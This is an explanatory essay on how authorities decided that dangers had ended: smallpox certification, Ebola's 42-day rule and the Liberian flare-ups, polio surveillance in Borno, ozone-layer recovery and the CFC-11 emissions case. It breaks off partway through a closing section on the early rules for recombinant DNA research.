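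Teams searched the whole of Somalia repeatedly, and between 67 and 76 per cent of the nomads interviewed in four successive surveys had seen a searcher. Teams also followed Somali pilgrims to Saudi Arabia in 1977, because an infected pilgrim could have spread the virus to dozens of countries.

Four commissions visited Djibouti, Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia at the same time in October 1979, because people moved constantly across the borders between them. Laboratories had tested 6,671 specimens from the four countries over the previous two years without finding smallpox. On 26 October 1979, exactly two years after Maalin's rash appeared, WHO announced in Nairobi that the Horn of Africa was free of the disease.

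### China's late and incomplete evidence

WHO had no access to mainland China until 1972, and for years afterwards it had little documentation that smallpox was gone beyond the government's assurances. Its smallpox unit asked travellers to look for people with pockmarks and received about 15 reports, all about adults. In 1975 Nepal's smallpox director examined 2,350 Tibetan refugees and found 43 with pockmarks, none younger than 14.

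In April 1978, Chinese officials refused a visit because they saw no need for outsiders to check that smallpox was gone, nearly two decades after China had eliminated it. After long informal negotiations, Fenner and the American epidemiologist Joel Breman spent 16 days in the country in July 1979. They found detailed local records of old outbreaks. They also found new survey results from Yunnan, the southern province where China's last known endemic cases had occurred. The surveyors had found no one under 20 with pockmarks there.

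Arita then asked the Global Commission's members by letter whether they were ready to certify China. Eight were, five wanted to discuss it at the December meeting, and six did not reply. At that meeting the Commission also had a report on Tibet, the main remaining gap. On 9 December 1979 it certified China and Democratic Kampuchea, and its members signed a parchment declaring the world free of smallpox. The World Health Assembly accepted that finding on 8 May 1980.

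The Commission did not know about 318 smallpox cases in northern China between 1962 and 1965. When vaccine ran short, some traditional practitioners had returned to variolation, which meant infecting people with live smallpox virus to make them immune. They had kept the virus in sealed jars of honey and maintained it by inoculating their own children every year. WHO learned of these outbreaks only in 1984. Zhao Kai had investigated them for a Chinese vaccine institute, and he was one of the three scientists who prepared the country report that Fenner and Breman reviewed.

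Successive accounts dated the end of smallpox in China to 1959, 1960, 1961 and finally 1965. The certificate was still correct, because even the latest of these dates was 14 years before certification. But the outbreaks show how much the commissions depended on what national authorities told them. Chinese scientists had detected the cases, so better surveillance would not have solved this problem.

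### Ruling out an animal host

If an animal had carried the virus, smallpox could have returned however carefully people had searched for human cases. Nobody could test every species. The Commission based its conclusion that smallpox would not return on laboratory research and on investigations of outbreaks during the campaign.

The outbreaks offered a practical test of whether smallpox had an animal host, because such a host should occasionally infect people who have had no contact with a human case, even in countries that have been free of smallpox for years. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* reports that investigators traced each of Uruguay's late outbreaks to someone exposed in Brazil. But they never established the source of an outbreak that began in northern Kenya in December 1976, although they thought it had probably come from Somalia.

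Monkeypox, a virus related to smallpox, infects both animals and people. Laboratories identified it in human specimens from Africa every year from 1970 to 1979, which showed that health services could detect this kind of infection. The evidence made an animal source of smallpox very unlikely but did not strictly exclude one, because a rarer source could have escaped notice.

### How much depended on the disease

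Smallpox was unusually easy to look for. Its victims were visibly ill, many survivors had facial scars, and the virus could persist only by causing new cases. Proving that the disease was gone took much more work where one of these advantages was weaker. Variola minor left few scars, which is why about three-quarters of all the specimens tested in 1978 and 1979 came from Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia.

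The procedure mattered most where people had reasons to hide cases, neglect their searches or believe too readily that they had succeeded. Rewards, repeat visits and sceptical neighbours would help to prevent the same errors with other dangers. They would not have been enough if the virus had spread silently or survived in wild animals. The procedure was also only partly responsible for the correct result, since the first commission examined the evidence from South America carelessly, and smallpox had in fact already gone from there.

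*Human poxvirus infection after the eradication of smallpox* reports that the unit kept investigating rumours of smallpox after the declaration, until it closed on 31 December 1987, and found no cases. This is the strongest later support for the declaration.

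## How long to wait after the last case: Ebola and polio

WHO's two-year wait worked for smallpox because the disease was easy to see and the virus did not linger in survivors. Ebola virus can survive in some patients for months or years after they recover, and most people infected with polio never fall ill. Both diseases have reappeared after health authorities had waited for what seemed long enough.

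### The 42-day rule

WHO allows a country to declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case. When Nigeria reached that point in October 2014, WHO (2014) explained that 42 days is twice Ebola's 21-day maximum incubation period, the longest time between infection and first symptoms. The count starts when the last known patient should no longer be able to infect anyone. *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the day of a second negative blood test, or of a safe burial if the patient died.

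Anyone the last patient infected should fall ill within 21 days. If health workers miss that case, the second 21 days give them a chance to notice the people infected next. *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities* (Plank, Hart and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning as a judgement that surveillance is unlikely to miss two generations of cases in a row. The doubling is only a rule of thumb. Someone who fell ill on day 21 could infect another person a week later, and that person might not fall ill until day 49, after the 42-day wait has ended.

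The rule also assumes that patients who have recovered and have no virus left in their blood can no longer infect others, but this proved false in Liberia.

### Liberia's four declarations

At the peak of the West African epidemic, in August and September 2014, Liberia reported 300 to 400 new cases a week. By March 2015 there were almost none. On 20 March, 30 days after health workers had isolated the previous patient, a laboratory confirmed Ebola in a woman in Monrovia, the capital. Christie, Davies-Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Possible Sexual Transmission of Ebola Virus*, found that her only known link to the disease was unprotected sex with a survivor. According to the review *Persistence and Sexual Transmission of Filoviruses*, the survivor had carried the virus for 179 days by then, and the virus in her blood differed from his by one letter of genetic code.

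She was Liberia's last known patient, and WHO's *The Ebola outbreak in Liberia is over* (2015) counted the 42 days from her burial on 28 March. Christie and colleagues published their findings on 8 May, the day before WHO declared the country free of Ebola. WHO had therefore counted from a case that already gave strong reason to doubt the rule.

| Liberia declared free | Start of the 42 days | What happened next |
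|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2015 | Burial on 28 March | Six confirmed cases near Monrovia from 29 June |
| 3 September 2015 | Second negative test on 22 July | Three cases in one Monrovia family in November |
| 14 January 2016 | Second negative test of the last patient | A woman brought the virus from Guinea around the start of April |
| 9 June 2016 | Second negative test of the last patient | The declaration held |

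The first flare-up began 51 days after the declaration. Its virus differed by only one genetic letter from a strain found in a different community nine months earlier, in September 2014. A virus that had spread from person to person for that long would probably have changed more, so investigators suspected that it had persisted in a survivor. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* also attributes the November cluster to a survivor.

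By the second declaration, if not earlier, WHO was following the 42 days with 90 days of heightened surveillance, as fitfortravel's *Ebola Virus Transmission in Liberia (Declared Over)* (2015) records. Its announcements also became more cautious. WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia; West Africa is at zero* (2016) warned on 14 January that more flare-ups were likely, and Sierra Leone confirmed a new case the next day.

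Den Boon, Marston and colleagues (2019), in *Ebola Virus Infection Associated with Transmission from Survivors*, identified 13 events in West Africa in which the virus had probably spread from a survivor more than 21 days after recovery. Five met the criteria for sexual transmission from a man to a woman. In two, the survivor had recovered more than a year earlier. Spread from survivors restarted transmission several times, even though the known events amount to only about one for every 800 of the region's more than 10,000 survivors. The list is probably incomplete.

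Surveillance often caught these events late. In ten of the 13, health workers diagnosed the first known patient only after death, or found that there had been earlier probable Ebola deaths. But most of the clusters ended within one further generation of cases, because the countries still had the staff and laboratories they had built up during the epidemic.

WHO ended the Ebola PHEIC, its formal international alarm, on 29 March 2016, during a flare-up in Guinea, and said that further clusters would occur. It accepted a residual risk that it believed health services could contain. Guinea had another epidemic in 2021, and the review *Viral RNA persistence and long-term consequences following acute infection* reports strong genetic evidence that the virus had persisted in a survivor for about six years. A waiting period that long would be impractical.

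### Estimating the probability that an outbreak is over

A fixed period also ignores differences between outbreaks. Several research groups have therefore tried to calculate the probability that no more cases will follow.

Djaafara and colleagues simulated the final phase of outbreaks modelled on the West African one. They added cases that surveillance would have missed, projected each outbreak 300 days ahead, and counted how often another case appeared. In most scenarios, confidence that the outbreak was over was below 46 per cent after 42 days. When each patient infected 0.6 others on average, confidence reached 95 per cent about 72 days after the last patient's first symptoms if earlier patients had been perfectly isolated, and after about 107 days if they had not.

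They proposed a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last patient's first symptoms, then 90 days of heightened surveillance before a final declaration. The date of first symptoms is usually better recorded than the date of recovery, and counting from it makes the result less sensitive to missed cases. But 63 days is shorter than either wait in the example above, so most of the assurance would have to come from the next 90 days.

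Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, reached a more optimistic result. In their model, an outbreak is over if none of the past patients turns out to have caused a further case. For a patient known to have infected *a* people so far, the probability of this is

[1 − *b*(1 − *F*)]^(*k* + *a*), where *b* = *R*/(*R* + *k*).

Here *F* is the share of a patient's onward cases that would normally have shown symptoms by now, and *R* is the average number of people a patient infects. The number *k* describes how unevenly patients spread the virus; when *k* is small, a few patients cause most infections. Multiplying the results for all patients gives the probability that the outbreak is over.

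Hart and colleagues used *R* = 0.95 and *k* = 0.18. With these values, once *F* has reached 95 per cent, a patient not known to have infected anyone has a 0.8 per cent chance of having caused a case that has yet to appear. For a patient known to have infected five people, the chance is 20 per cent, because such a patient is probably one of the few who spread the virus widely.

They applied the model to two outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), one of eight cases in 2017 and one of 130 cases in 2020. When the authorities declared the outbreaks over, the estimated risk of another case was 0.12 per cent for the first and 0.01 per cent for the second. A threshold of 1 per cent would have allowed declarations 12 and 23 days earlier, respectively.

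These low figures depend on the assumption that health workers had recorded every case without delay. Plank and colleagues allowed for late and missing reports in a third Congolese outbreak, which had 54 cases in 2018. They also assumed that once the response teams left, the virus would spread as fast as it had before they arrived. In their model, the probability of no further infections reached 95 per cent between 22 and 30 July, depending on the other assumptions. The 42-day rule led to a declaration on 24 July, within that range.

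The 95 per cent threshold is a choice. By the earlier comparison of the costs of declaring too early or too late, a 5 per cent risk is acceptable only if a renewed outbreak would cost less than 20 times as much as continuing the response. None of the three models includes infection from long-recovered survivors, so their estimates apply only to the ordinary chain of transmission. WHO's 2020 criteria, as Hart and colleagues describe them, make a similar distinction by keeping the 42 days but applying them to the end of the "acute phase".

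### The rule in the 2026 outbreak

WHO used the same count in 2026 for an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases, 15 of them imported from the DRC. Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026) reported the declaration on 27 August, 42 days after the last patient left hospital.

On 20 October, 54 days later, Nigeria confirmed a case in a traveller from Uganda. Investigators were still trying to establish where the traveller had been infected, according to a WHO notice in Pan-African News Wire's *Ebola Disease Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026). The case does not show that Uganda's declaration was wrong, because the traveller may have caught the virus elsewhere. Kenya's first patient that month, for example, had travelled from the DRC through Uganda.

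By 17 November, two provinces of the DRC had gone more than 42 days without a case, but 48 health zones still had active transmission, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Of the 720 deaths reported nationwide over the previous three weeks, 452 had occurred outside treatment centres. When so many patients die without reaching a treatment centre, 42 days without a reported case is weaker evidence that transmission has ended than it was in Uganda.

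### Polio's silent infections

Poliovirus multiplies in the gut, usually without making the person ill. Traditional surveillance looks for paralysed children, but only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. The probability that *n* infections paralyse nobody is therefore 0.995^*n*, or about 8 per cent for a chain of 500 infections.

| Infections in the chain | No one paralysed | No case found if surveillance detects 80% of paralysed people | No one paralysed if the ratio is 1 in 2,000 |
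|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 67% | 95% |
| 500 | 8% | 13% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 61% |

The last column matters because vaccination can make the virus harder to detect. Injected polio vaccine protects well against paralysis but much less well against infection of the gut. In 2013, sewage tests in Israel revealed that wild poliovirus was spreading, and it kept spreading for months without paralysing anyone.

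The waiting time also depends on how quickly the virus passes from person to person and how many people are infected at a time. Suppose that each infected person passes it on after ten days. A chain with only one infected person at a time would infect about 110 people in three years, with a 58 per cent chance of paralysing none of them. A chain with ten infected people at a time would infect about 1,100, with only a 0.4 per cent chance of paralysing none. Chains with one infected person at a time are the easiest to miss, but they are also the most likely to die out, because they end as soon as one person infects nobody else. The waiting time should therefore be based on the chance that the virus both survives and stays hidden.

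According to Djaafara and colleagues, Martin Eichner and Klaus Dietz ran simulations in 1996 that included the effects of chance, to estimate how long authorities must wait without a case for a given probability of error. Three years without a paralysed case gave roughly 95 per cent confidence that poliovirus had gone. The three-year standard was older than their model. An international commission had certified the Americas free of wild polio in 1994, three years after the last case, in Peru.

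Later certifications treated three years as a minimum. Before the vaccine switch of 2016, the global commission certified that wild poliovirus type 2 had been eradicated, some 16 years after its last detection. For type 3, it waited almost seven years, from November 2012 to October 2019.

### Nigeria, 2015–2016

WHO required less evidence to remove a country from its list of polio-endemic countries than to certify a region polio-free. It removed Nigeria from the list in September 2015, 14 months after the last known case of wild polio there. In August 2016 the Nigerian government reported that the virus had paralysed two children in the north-eastern state of Borno. Its closest known relative was a strain last seen in Borno in 2011, so this line of the virus had been spreading undetected for about five years.

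The armed group Boko Haram controlled parts of Borno, and neither vaccinators nor surveillance staff could reach many settlements. Silent infections alone are unlikely to explain such a long gap. If the virus had infected ten people every ten days for five years, the chance that it would paralyse nobody would have been about one in 10,000. Some children had almost certainly been paralysed without anyone reporting their cases.

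A three-year wait from July 2014 would have prevented this mistake, since the new cases were found after 25 months. But it would have worked partly by luck, because the same line of virus had already gone undetected for more than three years. The African region received its certificate in August 2020, four years after the last wild cases in Borno.

### What a quiet interval shows

The 8 per cent in the polio example is the chance of silence if a chain of 500 infections exists. It is not the chance that such a chain exists, which also depends on how likely one seemed beforehand. If *p* is that earlier probability and *m* is the chance that the chain would go unnoticed, the probability after a quiet interval is

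*pm*/(*pm* + 1 − *p*).

If *m* is 8 per cent, silence lowers a probability of 50 per cent to about 7.5 per cent, but a probability of 90 per cent only to about 42 per cent. If *m* is 100 per cent, silence does not change the probability.

In the unreachable parts of Borno, *m* was close to 100 per cent because surveillance staff could not get in. Waiting longer would hardly have helped until they could. In Liberia, *m* was also high for the danger from survivors, because the virus can persist in a healthy person without causing a case, and even a good health service would then have no case to find. Waiting longer would have helped a little there, since fewer survivors carry the virus as time passes.

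## Judging a slow recovery: the ozone layer

Health authorities can count the days since the last case of a disease, but ozone depletion has no comparable event to count from. The damage fades over decades, and the weather makes it look better or worse from one year to the next. Scientists therefore have to judge whether ozone is really increasing, and whether the increase is because countries stopped making the chemicals that destroy it.

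### How CFCs destroy ozone and what the treaty controls

CFCs barely react with anything near the ground, so they circulate for decades before reaching the upper stratosphere. There, as NASA explains, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃) and then passes it to a loose oxygen atom (O):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

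ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged at the end of the cycle and can start it again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Bromine does the same more efficiently, but there is less of it in the air.

Newsbomb's *Η τρύπα του όζοντος το 2026 και η πορεία προς το 2060* (2026) describes how clouds form in the isolated, very cold air of the Antarctic winter stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone quickly once sunlight returns. The ozone hole therefore opens every southern spring, and its size depends on both the amount of chlorine and the weather.

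The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of about 100 ozone-depleting substances. The main groups include hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl bromide (Braun, 2023). Developing countries have later deadlines than rich ones and receive money from the treaty's Multilateral Fund. WMO (2025) credits the treaty with phasing out over 99 per cent of the production and consumption of controlled substances. In 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacement refrigerants that do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate.

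The treaty does not stop old products from leaking. It also exempts controlled substances that factories use up as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals.

### The 1980 baseline and the stages of recovery

Scientists measure recovery against the ozone values of 1980. The year is convenient because satellites have tracked Antarctic ozone since 1979 and the hole grew quickly soon after 1980. But the ozone layer was already slightly damaged in 1980, so a return to that year's values would leave that damage in place. Ozone overhead is measured in Dobson units, and about 300 is typical at mid-latitudes. The ozone hole is the area with less than 220 units, a threshold chosen because nobody had observed lower values before 1979. According to NASA, the lowest value was already 194 in 1979, and it fell to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

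WMO's 2006 assessment divided recovery into three stages. Ozone first declines more slowly, then rises above its lowest values, and finally is no longer significantly affected by ozone-depleting substances. For either of the first two stages, the change must be statistically significant and result from falling chlorine and bromine, so a few mild Antarctic springs would not be enough.

The final stage of recovery can come after ozone returns to its 1980 level. Carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone there, so in some regions ozone may return to its 1980 level while chlorine is still well above its own. Conversely, if the winds over the Antarctic changed permanently, ozone could stay low after the chlorine had gone.

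Chlorine and bromine are easier to follow than ozone because the weather affects them less. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone layer is slowly healing* (2023) reports from the 2022 assessment that chlorine had fallen by 11.5 per cent since its peak in 1993 and bromine by 14.5 per cent since 1999. In IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025), the NOAA scientist Stephen Montzka says that, since about 2000, levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen a third of the way back to what they were before the ozone hole. His figure is not directly comparable with the other two, which are percentage falls from the peak.

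If it took 25 years to get a third of the way, it would take 75 to get all the way, ending in about 2075. This is only a rough check, since the decline should slow as less of the chemicals remains.

### The ozone holes of 2025 and 2026

The Antarctic ozone holes of 2025 and 2026 differed greatly in size.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average area, 7 September to 13 October | 18.7 million km² | 25 million km² |
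| Largest area on a single day | 22.9 million km² (9 September) | 27.1 million km² (18 September) |
| Rank | Fifth smallest since 1992 | Seventh largest in 48 years |

The hole's average area grew by 6.3 million km² in one year, although chlorine levels hardly changed. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, estimated in The Pulse of NH that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 2.6 to 5.2 million km²) larger with as much chlorine and bromine in the air as in 2000. The change in weather from one year to the next thus had a larger effect than a quarter of a century of falling chlorine.

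Large weather systems normally rise from the lower atmosphere and disturb the polar vortex, but in August and September 2026 they were unusually weak. The NOAA scientist Amy Butler explains in Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026) that the vortex's strongest winds therefore stayed several degrees of latitude away from the pole, enclosing a wider area in which ozone could be destroyed. The hole was wide but not exceptionally deep. Balloon instruments at the South Pole measured a minimum of 105 Dobson units, compared with the record low of 92 there in 2006.

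One small ozone hole, like one large one, is weak evidence of the long-term trend. WMO attributed the small hole of 2024 partly to natural causes. The 2025 hole's rank depends on where the record begins. IT-Online reports that it was only the 14th smallest in the 46 years since 1979, but that longer record includes the early years, when the hole was still forming.

The date on which the hole begins to form may be a better sign of recovery. With less chlorine in the air, depletion should start later, and WMO's 2025 bulletin called the persistent later start a "robust indication of initial recovery". But this date also varies from year to year. WMO found that depletion began relatively early in 2025 and was fastest at the start of September, much earlier than in previous years, even though the hole stayed small.

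A simple calculation shows how many years of data are needed. Suppose that falling chlorine shrinks the hole by 0.15 million km² a year, roughly the rate that Newman's estimate implies, and that the weather typically moves each year's area by 3 million km² in either direction. If *σ* is this yearly scatter, the standard error of a trend fitted to *n* years is about

*σ*√(12/*n*³).

After ten years, the standard error of the estimated trend is 0.33 million km² a year, more than twice the trend. The error takes about 27 years to fall to half the trend, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. To get an answer sooner, researchers have to find a measurement that the weather affects less.

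### Separating chemistry from weather

*Emergence of healing in the Antarctic ozone layer* (2016), by Susan Solomon and colleagues, found signs of recovery by studying September instead of October, when the hole is usually deepest. By October, chlorine has destroyed nearly all the ozone at some heights, so slightly less chlorine makes little difference. In September the destruction is still under way, and its speed depends more on how much chlorine there is.

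"Emergence of healing in the Antarctic ozone layer", published in 2016, compared balloon and satellite measurements since 2000 with a computer model of the atmosphere. One run of the model included each year's actual weather and volcanic eruptions, another left out the eruptions, and a third repeated the same weather every year so that only the chemistry could change. The September hole had shrunk by more than 4 million km², and in the model more than half of this was due to falling chlorine and bromine. At 90 per cent confidence, the margin of error was almost as large as the shrinkage, so the evidence was not overwhelming. But the model also accounted for the record October hole of 2015, which seemed to contradict a recovery. In the model, that hole resulted from particles from the eruption of Calbuco, a volcano in Chile.

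Peidong Wang, Solomon and colleagues used a stricter test in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025). Less chlorine should raise ozone more at certain heights and in certain months. They used simulations to work out this pattern, called a fingerprint, and to estimate how closely natural variation alone could match it. They then measured how closely the satellite data since 2005 matched the fingerprint. By 2018 the match was strong enough to attribute the recovery mainly to the fall in ozone-depleting substances with 95 per cent confidence. Chance weather can easily produce a small hole, but it is much less likely to reproduce the expected changes across many months and heights. The 95 per cent figure uses data only up to 2018, before the run of large holes from 2020 to 2023.

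Those large holes led Hannah Kessenich and colleagues to dissent in *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* (2023). They examined ozone at different heights, day by day and month by month, and they too found signs of recovery in early spring. But October ozone in the middle stratosphere at the core of the hole had fallen by 26 per cent since 2004. They linked the loss to changes in the air that sinks into the polar vortex from the mesosphere, the layer above the stratosphere.

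Martin Jucker, an atmospheric scientist at the University of New South Wales, objected to their choice of years. They excluded 2002 and 2019, when unusual weather kept the hole small, but included 2020 to 2022, which were also exceptional. Earlier research had partly attributed the large holes of those years to smoke from the Australian bushfires and a volcanic eruption. The objection is serious because removing small holes from the record and ending it with large ones makes any decline in ozone look steeper.

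The dissent is compatible with the other two studies, because chlorine can do less damage in September while changes in the winds reduce ozone in October. The disagreement matters more for the forecast. If the October losses came from a few unusual years, they will not delay recovery much, but if climate change is permanently altering the vortex, removing the chlorine may not be enough to restore ozone to its 1980 level. The small holes of 2024 and 2025 weaken the case for a steady decline in October, but two years are too few to settle the question.

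### A forecast that scientists keep revising

Hundreds of experts write and review a new scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years, and no single finding by a commission will settle whether it has recovered. The recovery dates given earlier come from the 2022 assessment and range from about 2040 for most of the world to 2066 for the Antarctic.

NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) announces the release of the next edition's 55-page executive summary, with the full report to follow at the end of December. According to NOAA's timetable, outside scientists reviewed drafts in autumn 2025 and April 2026, and the panel met in Geneva in July to review the summary. The new edition also covers the effects of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the climate by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere.

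The expected recovery date for the Antarctic ozone layer has moved later in some public statements. In November 2025, NASA and NOAA scientists gave the late 2060s. A year later, The Pulse of NH reported their estimate as the 2070s, without giving a reason or linking the change to the new assessment. Later that month, Newsbomb's account of European Space Agency data still gave the 2060s. A shift of a few years matters little to anyone planning for the 2060s, but it would matter if it came from emissions that the earlier forecast had left out.

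### What the phase-out missed

The clearest violation of the treaty involved CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, but Montzka and colleagues showed in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that somebody was still releasing large amounts.

They didn't need to inspect any factories. If *B* is the total amount of the gas in the atmosphere, Δ*B* the change in that amount over a year, and *τ* the average time in years that the gas lasts, then the year's emissions are approximately

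*E* = Δ*B* + *B*/*τ*.

CFC-11 lasts about 50 years, so without new emissions its concentration should fall by about 2 per cent a year. Because old foam was still leaking the gas, the concentration fell more slowly than that, but steadily. After 2012 the decline slowed by about half. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter, and leaks from old products should not have increased so suddenly.

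A global average can't show where a gas comes from. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and traced the air back along the winds. They attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could do this only because the stations lay downwind. Large parts of the world had no such stations, so the researchers could not locate the rest of the increase.

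After the treaty's parties took up the matter, emissions fell back to about their pre-2012 level. Le Canadian's *Cooling Paradox Must Be Addressed* (2021) reports that the treaty's scientific panel expected the extra emissions to have no statistically significant effect on the Antarctic hole or on global recovery. The episode is only a qualified success for monitoring, because the extra emissions had gone on for about six years before anyone published the evidence.

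Old equipment is a slower problem. Building insulation and landfills still contain banned chemicals, and projections of recovery already include their gradual release. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) cites an estimate that equipment in Vietnam alone held about 49,000 tonnes of HCFCs and HFCs in 2024. Only the HCFCs damage ozone. Vietnam has few facilities for collecting and destroying either type, and the amount in discarded equipment is expected to almost quadruple by 2050.

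Feedstocks may delay recovery more than the illegal CFC-11 did, even though their use is legal. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) re-examined why the treaty exempts them. Its negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of production would escape into the air and that production would decline. According to the study's figures, as given in the magazine Down To Earth (2026), reported feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes. Multiplying the two increases gives emissions about 19 times what they would have been if use had stayed at its 2000 level and leakage had matched the negotiators' assumption.

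The study estimates that, at current rates, these emissions could delay the recovery of ozone at mid-latitudes by seven years, with a range of six to 11. Down To Earth puts the new date at about 2073, which conflicts with the forecast of 2040 for most of the world. The 2073 date probably refers to when the combined effect of chlorine and bromine returns to its 1980 level. The 2022 assessment expected this to happen at mid-latitudes in about 2066, decades after ozone itself recovers.

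The delay could be shorter than estimated if governments restrict feedstocks or require factories to leak less. But the estimate weakens the assurance that recovery is on track as long as countries obey the treaty, because a country could comply fully and still add to the delay.

### A shrinking network and the Kigali meeting

In September 2026, WMO warned that scientists were losing the ability to track the recovery over the long term. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported the warning alongside the good news that the 2025 hole was small. The timing is unfortunate because a small hole could easily make the measurements seem less necessary.

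Long records are hard to keep even with adequate funding. NASA's yearly maps since 1979 combine data from several generations of satellite instruments and have a gap in 1995. Scientists have to compare old and new instruments carefully, or a difference between them could look like a change in ozone. If a station closes, the missing years can't be measured later, and a trend that already takes more than two decades to detect may take even longer.

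In 2021, after the CFC-11 case, the treaty's scientific panel pointed out gaps in the network that measures ozone-depleting gases. Governments do not always welcome what the measurements show. The IISD account of the parties' 2025 meeting lists discrepancies between atmospheric measurements and reported emissions among the meeting's more contentious subjects. One such discrepancy concerns HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacturing that warms the climate but does not damage ozone. KT Press reports that it was still a concern when the parties met again in Kigali in November 2026.

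Campaigners asked that meeting to close the regional gaps in monitoring and to act on emissions from chemical production, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. African governments proposed measures against illegal trade. The main financial decision was the Multilateral Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029. AllAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* reports that the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. That is 28 per cent less than the $965 million for the previous three years. The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test*.

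The shortfall threatens the climate more than the ozone layer, because much of the money is for reducing HFCs. But the fund also helps developing countries finish phasing out HCFCs, train customs officers and technicians, and collect old refrigerants before they escape. The forecast of recovery depends on countries continuing this work for decades after most people have stopped worrying about the ozone hole.

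## Relaxing the rules on a new technology: recombinant DNA

The molecular biologists who developed the recombinant DNA technique raised the alarm themselves in the early 1970s. Scientists restricted the technique even though it had not hurt anyone. They then had to decide when the restrictions could end, but unlike scientists judging the recovery of the ozone layer, they had no damage to measure. Within a decade, several of the biologists who had raised the alarm were arguing that they had exaggerated the danger.

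Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have put together from the DNA of different organisms. Bacteria that receive it copy it whenever they divide and may use it to make a product such as human insulin.

### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Robert Pollack, then teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, feared that such bacteria might give people cancer. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson later issued the rules as director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), so he was well informed but hardly neutral.

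By 1973 researchers could join DNA from very different sources, and participants at a scientific meeting asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. Berg led the resulting committee, which in July 1974 called on scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

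About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to resume the research. Berg had chosen the invitees, nearly all of them molecular biologists. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate their own field wisely without the public, but the conference never formally discussed it. When a British bacteriologist asked which members of one expert panel had handled germs that cause epidemics, the panel members admitted they had little such experience.

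The participants agreed overwhelmingly that work should continue with safeguards. They also took up the idea of biological containment, which means using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning Berg called a vote on a provisional statement that still lacked final wording, and only four or five people opposed it. One of them was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 call for a moratorium.

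### The 1976 guidelines

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules. In June 1976 NIH released full guidelines for its own laboratories and the researchers it funded (NIH, 1976). The Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* notes that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned each of the others a level of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to a sealed one, and a level of biological containment. More worrying experiments needed higher levels of both. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes how other federal agencies adopted the rules, while Congress considered 16 bills in 1977 and passed none. Private companies could therefore choose whether to comply.

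Some local governments wanted to decide for themselves whether to allow the research. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted the two most tightly contained classes of work and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions. This suggests that outsiders would not necessarily have been more restrictive than the scientists.

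### What the safety tests covered

One of the Asilomar working groups had described three ways recombinant DNA might do harm. An added gene could cause a bacterium to make a poison. It could make the bacterium more infectious or help it live in new places. Or the DNA itself could get into the cells of an animal or plant. The evidence NIH later relied on dealt mainly with the second and third dangers, and mostly in a single laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12.

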